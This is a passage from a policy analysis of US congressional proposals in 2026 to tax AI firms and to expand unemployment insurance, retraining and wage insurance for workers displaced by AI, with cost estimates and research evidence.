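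At the starting rate, the program would be small. Every $100 billion of AI sales would bring in $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs if each costs $75,000 a year with benefits and administration. Funding a job for each of the 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 would take about $356 billion in taxable sales. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about replacing millions of workers. That is true only if AI also sells badly. If companies buy a lot of AI to help their staff, the government will collect plenty of money but have few displaced workers to spend it on.

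Casar chose jobs over payments because he finds a small universal income "dystopic" and thinks people want to contribute. He said job training would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", but his bill allows up to 20% of the money to go to training.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It would create three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI usage and one on AI firms' "excess profits". The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which a council of experts from labor, higher education and other fields would oversee. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid to the Treasury over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The bill had no cosponsors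 when Kelly introduced it, and his office did not give Roll Call an estimate of how much the taxes would raise.

In a Senate speech, Mark Kelly made much the same moral argument as Sanders, that AI companies owe the public a share of their wealth (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*). But Kelly would spend the money mostly on protecting workers and would not take voting shares in the companies.

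Part of the fund would pay for "service-to-career pathways", paid positions that lead to jobs relying on human judgment, trust or physical presence. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that these positions could give entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out a chance to gain experience (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). This fits the evidence on young workers well. The fund would also support small businesses.

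The most expensive part is probably unemployment insurance, the federal and state system that pays part of lost wages for a limited time. Kelly would raise benefits to at least 75% of the former wage for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $750 a week, or $19,500 over 26 weeks. If the state already pays $400, the additional cost is $350 a week. Nearly two million people were drawing regular benefits in a typical week of 2025. If all of them received an extra $350 a week, whatever the reason they lost their jobs, it would cost about $35 billion a year and use up the initial $30 billion in less than twelve months.

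The taxes would then have to fund the program, but revenue from two of them, on excess profits and on advertising, might fall in an AI bust just as more people needed benefits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, according to Ramzanali, so a tax on excess profits would at first raise nothing from them. Advertising is a larger and steadier source, but Google's parent company would owe that tax even if AI had displaced no one.

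The usage tax has a different problem because it measures AI use by the size of the data, which is a poor guide to the work that went into producing it. The tax writer Andrew Leahey (2026) pointed out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, and he argued in Bloomberg Tax that the bill does not connect the technology well with economic harm. Ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words of English, enough for an AI agent to settle several customer complaints that an employee would otherwise have handled. A 100-megabyte video generated for fun is 10,000 times as large. A tax by the kilobyte would fall heavily on video and hardly at all on the text and code that compete with office workers' output. Casar's tax avoids this because it is based on the price of the tokens.

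### Would the taxes keep anyone in work?

Before introducing the bill, Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should both slow job loss and fund jobs. His starting rates are too low to slow job loss much. A 3% tax on $60,000 of AI services is $1,800, which offsets 39% of the payroll tax an employer avoids by replacing a $60,000 employee. That could change the decision when the AI and the employee cost about the same, but AI that can do a job often costs far less than the worker. If it costs $12,000 a year, the employer saves $52,590 by replacing the employee, and Casar's tax reduces the savings by $360. Congress would have to tax AI at more than 400% to make the employee cheaper.

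A tax on all AI use also falls on uses that don't replace workers. A token tax costs just as much when AI helps a nurse write up notes as when it replaces a clerk.

| Tax | What it falls on | Incentive to keep workers |
|---|---|---|
| Levy per job cut | Layoffs | Strong for current staff, but discourages hiring |
| End of fast write-offs | Equipment purchases | Weak, about 2% of a machine's price |
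| Casar's tax | AI sales or token value | Weak at 2 to 3%, stronger if rates rise |
| Kelly's usage tax | Volume of data | Poorly aimed at jobs |
| Kelly's advertising tax | Advertising revenue | None |
| Kelly's excess profits tax | High profits | Little or none |

A levy of, say, $10,000 per job cut would influence employers much more than one of $360. But employers who expect to pay it would be more careful about hiring, so the levy would protect people who already have jobs and might make it harder for others to find their first.

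Cutting payroll taxes would avoid that trade-off. The $3 billion raised from each $100 billion of AI sales could cover the employer's payroll tax for about 650,000 workers earning $60,000, though most of them would have kept their jobs anyway. The same money might do more for employment if it covered only new hires under 25. Neither Casar nor Kelly has included payroll tax relief in the plan.

Taxes on data centers are even less directly tied to employers' decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants an excise tax on the energy data centers use to fund health care, jobs and education. A House bill from Andrea Salinas of Oregon gives a sense of the likely scale. She estimates that a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

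### Would they slow AI or send it abroad?

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objects that if Congress taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that he would rather see the technology advance in the United States than in China. The strength of his objection depends on the tax. A company can escape a tax on American data centers by building the next one in another country, and Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, make this criticism of Warner's plan and of a similar one from Senator Ron Wyden. Moving servers abroad would not avoid a tax on AI sold to American customers if it also applied to foreign sellers. A tax that also covered American companies' sales abroad would put them at a disadvantage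 there, but a 3% difference in price is unlikely to decide who leads in AI. Rounds's objection would be stronger if high unemployment had pushed Casar's rates well above 3%.

Kelly answered in his speech that the United States has to stay at the forefront of technology while also protecting Americans. This states the goal without explaining why companies would stay. Not all Republicans share Rounds's view. Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad".

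The Tax Foundation argues more broadly that Congress should not design taxes around one technology. It notes that AI could affect the economy in many ways, and its analyst Alex Muresianu told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized". He wants reforms that would be sound in any case. Lautz and colleagues would let every business recover its investment costs under the same rules and then tax the profits. A tax on profits has an advantage over a tax on tokens because it does not discourage a company from using AI where it is worth its cost.

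Casar replies that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a token tax grows as AI use and unemployment grow, "tying the solution to the problem". This is only partly convincing, because AI use can grow without unemployment growing. Ramzanali makes a stronger argument for not relying on the ordinary profit tax. The leading AI developers make no profit to tax, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of that tax is only delayed, because a company that deducts a data center today can't deduct it again later, but workers who lose their jobs in 2027 will need the money that year.

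Economists further to the left also doubt that a special AI tax is the best tool. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect it to slow adoption and still raise less than its supporters hope, according to Leddy. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Patel and Gordon complain that lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. They would tax all income from capital more heavily, since AI's gains are likely to go mostly to owners. ITEP, a left-leaning tax institute, suggests taxing large investment gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs, so that the founders of an AI company would owe something even if the company never reported a profit. Such a tax could reach much more of AI's wealth than a 3% tax on sales, but it would not change an employer's choice between a worker and a machine.

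## What would protect workers without a claim on AI companies' profits?

People who lose their jobs need money within weeks, whether or not Congress ever taxes AI companies or takes shares in them. The United States already has unemployment insurance for this, and several Senate Democrats want it to pay more, last longer and cover more people. Members of both parties have also proposed counting the jobs that AI displaces and paying for retraining.

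### Unemployment insurance now

States tax employers to pay for unemployment benefits, which usually last up to 26 weeks, and set most of the rules on who qualifies and how much they get. The federal government pays for administration and typically at least half of "extended benefits", the extra weeks available when unemployment is high, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Congress often adds temporary programs in recessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2025).

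Unemployment benefits depend heavily on the state. Florida has for years paid at most $275 a week, and for only 12 weeks when unemployment is low, which comes to a maximum of $3,300. Washington State pays some workers more than $1,000 a week for 26 weeks.

Most unemployed Americans don't receive unemployment benefits. In a typical month of 2025, about seven million people were out of work and fewer than two million were drawing regular benefits. Many of the others had quit, used up their benefits, worked for themselves or never held a job. Some qualified but did not apply. Employers' state tax rates also rise when former employees collect benefits, which gives them a reason to contest claims. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* found that claims in 2026 were not rising when unemployment rose, so the system may respond weakly to AI layoffs too.

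### What Wyden would change

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. His cosponsors are Michael Bennet, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The draft would set national minimums and enforce them through an existing employer tax. Employers owe 6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but a credit cuts the rate to 0.6% if their state's law meets federal standards. In a state that refused to comply, the annual tax could rise from $42 to $420 a worker. States would have until January 2028 to change their laws.

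Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. According to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, the weekly benefit would be the lower of two amounts:

- 75% of the worker's earnings in the best quarter of the past year or so, divided by 13 weeks
- the state's maximum benefit, which could be no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage

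Suppose a Florida worker earned $1,200 a week and the state's average wage is $1,350. The worker's best quarter's earnings are $15,600, and 75% of that divided by 13 is $900. The lowest weekly maximum the state could set is also $900, so the worker would receive $900 a week for 26 weeks. The total, $23,400, is seven times what Florida pays now.

A programmer who had earned $2,400 a week would also receive $900, or 37.5% of the old wage, if the state set the lowest permitted maximum. The promised 75% would be guaranteed only to people who earn less than eight-ninths of their state's average wage. Many of the office workers most exposed to AI earn more than that.

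The draft also makes it easier to take part-time work by requiring states to ignore earnings up to a third of the weekly benefit. If the $1,200 worker found a part-time job paying $500, the state would ignore $300. If it deducted the other $200 dollar for dollar, it would pay $700 in benefits, and the worker would again have $1,200 a week. But between $300 and $900 of earnings, every extra dollar earned would reduce benefits by a dollar, so the worker would have little reason to add hours before finding a full-time job.

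### More weeks and more people

Benefits would last longer when unemployment rose. Wyden built the draft on an earlier bill, and Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) gives that bill's schedule:

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
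| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

News accounts of the 2026 draft give a lower total. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes it as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, and Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that 8.5% unemployment would trigger the 52 weeks.

With unemployment at 4.0%, the country is far from any of these levels. The 2025 bill also had a more sensitive trigger, which added 13 weeks when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. In a labor force of about 170 million, half a point is 850,000 people, six times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. AI could therefore do serious damage in a few occupations without triggering any extra weeks. People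 who give up looking for work would not count toward the trigger.

Critics of longer benefits argue that they encourage people to stay unemployed, and there is some truth in this. Katz and Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of available benefits lengthens the average recipient's unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks, so 26 more weeks would add four or five weeks. Some of that time goes into finding a better job, and the effect is probably smaller when jobs are scarce.

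The draft would also create a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others outside the regular system. The 2025 version paid $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total. It also covered people looking for their first job, making this one of the few proposals that would directly help young people who can't find one. Every million people drawing $250 a week would cost $13 billion a year.

Work sharing, another part of the plan, has the same aim as Sanders's shorter week but costs the employer much less. Suppose a firm has 100 employees on $800 a week and needs 20% less labor. Instead of laying off 20 people, it could put everyone on 32 hours and pay them $640. Each worker would also receive 20% of a $600 weekly benefit, or $120, for a total of $760. The firm's hourly labor cost would stay the same. Many states already run such programs, and the 2025 bill would have required every state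 to do so. But states designed work sharing for temporary slumps, and if AI permanently reduces a firm's need for labor, the benefits will run out before that need recovers.

Transition Wages is the part Wyden aimed most directly at AI. It would support displaced workers while they retrain, for up to 26 additional weeks according to Blake, who also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. The two figures would agree if the draft kept the 78 weeks in the 2025 schedule, since adding 26 makes 104 weeks, or two years. A separate pilot program would help with tuition.

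Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data center operators, first outlined in August, to pay for worker assistance (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). The tax package would also end several tax breaks for data centers, including fast write-offs and research credits (Senate Finance Committee, 2026, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*). Together, the tax and the benefits would combine worker protection with redistribution, but they are in separate drafts, so Congress could improve unemployment insurance even if it rejected the tax.

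### Who lost a job to AI?

Regular unemployment benefits go to people laid off for any reason, but Transition Wages would require someone to decide whether AI caused the layoff, which is often unclear. If a company's sales fall by a tenth while its new software answers a tenth of its customers' calls, it would be hard to say which led to a particular employee's layoff.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening the system for everyone and warns that a stand-alone AI program would face problems with eligibility and getting Congress to renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had both problems. The program began in 1962 and gave extra benefits and training to people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Workers had to petition the Labor Department to certify that trade was the cause. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and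 the department stopped certifying new groups of workers.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, want to measure AI's effect on jobs first. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant positions they had left unfilled for that reason. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to some privately held companies.

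The question about unfilled positions is the bill's best feature, because the gap in young workers' employment comes mainly from reduced hiring, which doesn't show up in layoff figures. It is also the hardest question to answer accurately, since companies rarely record why they didn't advertise a job.

New York's experience suggests that employers would report few AI-related layoffs. In March 2025 the state began asking companies that file advance notice of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had answered yes. Yet employers across the country had publicly blamed AI for 48,414 job cuts in the first ten months of 2025, according to Built In.

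A company may please investors by attributing job cuts to AI, but doing so on a government form can bring it only bad publicity. A national survey based on the same kind of self-reporting would therefore probably undercount job cuts caused by AI. The Labor Department would learn more by combining payroll records with separate data on which firms use AI, since employers would then not have to name a cause.

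The Hawley–Warner bill is one of six that Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning reviewed in GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. The others include the Workforce of the Future Act of 2025 and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. All six were introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 and explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on work. Most would collect data or fund pilot programs. That makes them cheap and easy for both parties to support, but they would do little for someone laid off next year.

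In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state AI laws, but it would also affect how employers manage layoffs and treat workers who raise concerns about AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, argues that companies should disclose when AI is "a substantial factor" in a mass layoff. Employers would decide what counts as substantial unless the law defined it.

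Google has endorsed several of the bipartisan workforce bills, and in June it added eight more proposals on training and worker support. They would cost the company much less than Kelly's tax on digital advertising.

### Does retraining work?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent for Transition Wages, and it worked better than its reputation suggests. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman studied about 300,000 displaced workers. Each group's petition went to a Labor Department investigator almost at random, and some investigators approved more petitions than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get into the program.

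Workers who got in gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't. Their yearly earnings advantage had disappeared by then. Training can evidently help people through a bad period without permanently raising their pay, and new skills could lose their value sooner if AI overtakes them.

Ordinary job training has a weaker record. In an experiment for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned about 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings. Access to training money produced no measurable further gain within 30 months, but many people who were refused the money found training elsewhere, which made any benefit harder to detect.

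Those results support a modest bill from Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. It would let states offer basic re-employment help as soon as a worker files an unemployment claim. States now have to approve the claim before they can offer one federally funded form of this help, so most people wait several weeks for it, according to Coons's office.

Some training programs do much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. Earnings rose by 12 to 34% after training. These programs screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, work closely with employers and offer extra support, so a national program open to every displaced worker would probably achieve less.

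Wage insurance may be a better use of the money for older workers. It pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered half the loss for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $48,000 to $38,000 would get $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years and increased total earnings over four years by more than $18,000. The program paid for itself because people who returned to work sooner paid more tax and drew fewer benefits.

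The evidence on wage insurance comes mostly from manufacturing workers near 50, and a programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have earned too much to qualify. Wage insurance also offers nothing to a graduate with no previous wage. Still, its absence from the listed contents of Wyden's draft is surprising, because it has better evidence behind it than most of what Congress is considering.

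### What Republicans propose

The Trump administration is relying on economic growth and training. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, predicts that AI will complement people's work rather than replace it. It directs the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs, pay for rapid retraining where AI displaces workers, and help train electricians and other tradespeople to build data centers. Trump had already set a target of a million new apprentices. The Republican tax law of 2025 also opened federal Pell Grants, which help lower-income students pay for college, to courses as short as eight weeks. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of its students finish and 70% find work.

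Those conditions are sensible, and apprenticeships share the close ties to employers that the best training programs have. There is also good evidence that growth protects people who lose their jobs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter followed men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the long run, those laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

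But 1.4 years' pay is still a large loss. Wyden's 26 weeks of benefits at 75% of pay would replace about a quarter of it, and the administration has proposed no comparable increase. The growth argument also looks weaker after a year in which companies invested heavily in AI while the economy added few jobs. Training more electricians makes sense while data centers are being built, but it would do little for a 58-year-old customer service representative.

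Hawley is further from the administration than one might expect of a Republican. When he introduced the reporting bill, he echoed Amodei's warning of 10 to 20% unemployment. He has spoken favorably of taxing AI companies, whereas Rounds fears that taxes would drive the technology abroad. Hawley also wants to give workers more of a say through their unions. His Faster Labor Contracts Act would require employers to start bargaining within ten days of a new union's request. If the two sides could not agree, they would go to mediation, then binding arbitration. While negotiating its first contract, a union could demand notice before the company automates jobs, or retraining for the people affected. Most private-sector workers have no union, so they would not benefit unless they formed one.

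### After the November elections

None of these bills has become law. Wyden's earlier Senate bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), counted Sanders among its sponsors but was still in the Finance Committee in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In October, Blake said the new draft was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled that committee.

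The Democratic victories change this. Wyden is in line to become chairman in January and could schedule a vote on his own bill. Sanders's committee normally handles the Labor Department's reporting rules. Trump could still veto either bill, but the reporting bill would be easier to enact because it has a Republican sponsor and costs little. Wyden's draft has no Republican cosponsor and would require many Republican-led states to raise benefits they have deliberately kept low.
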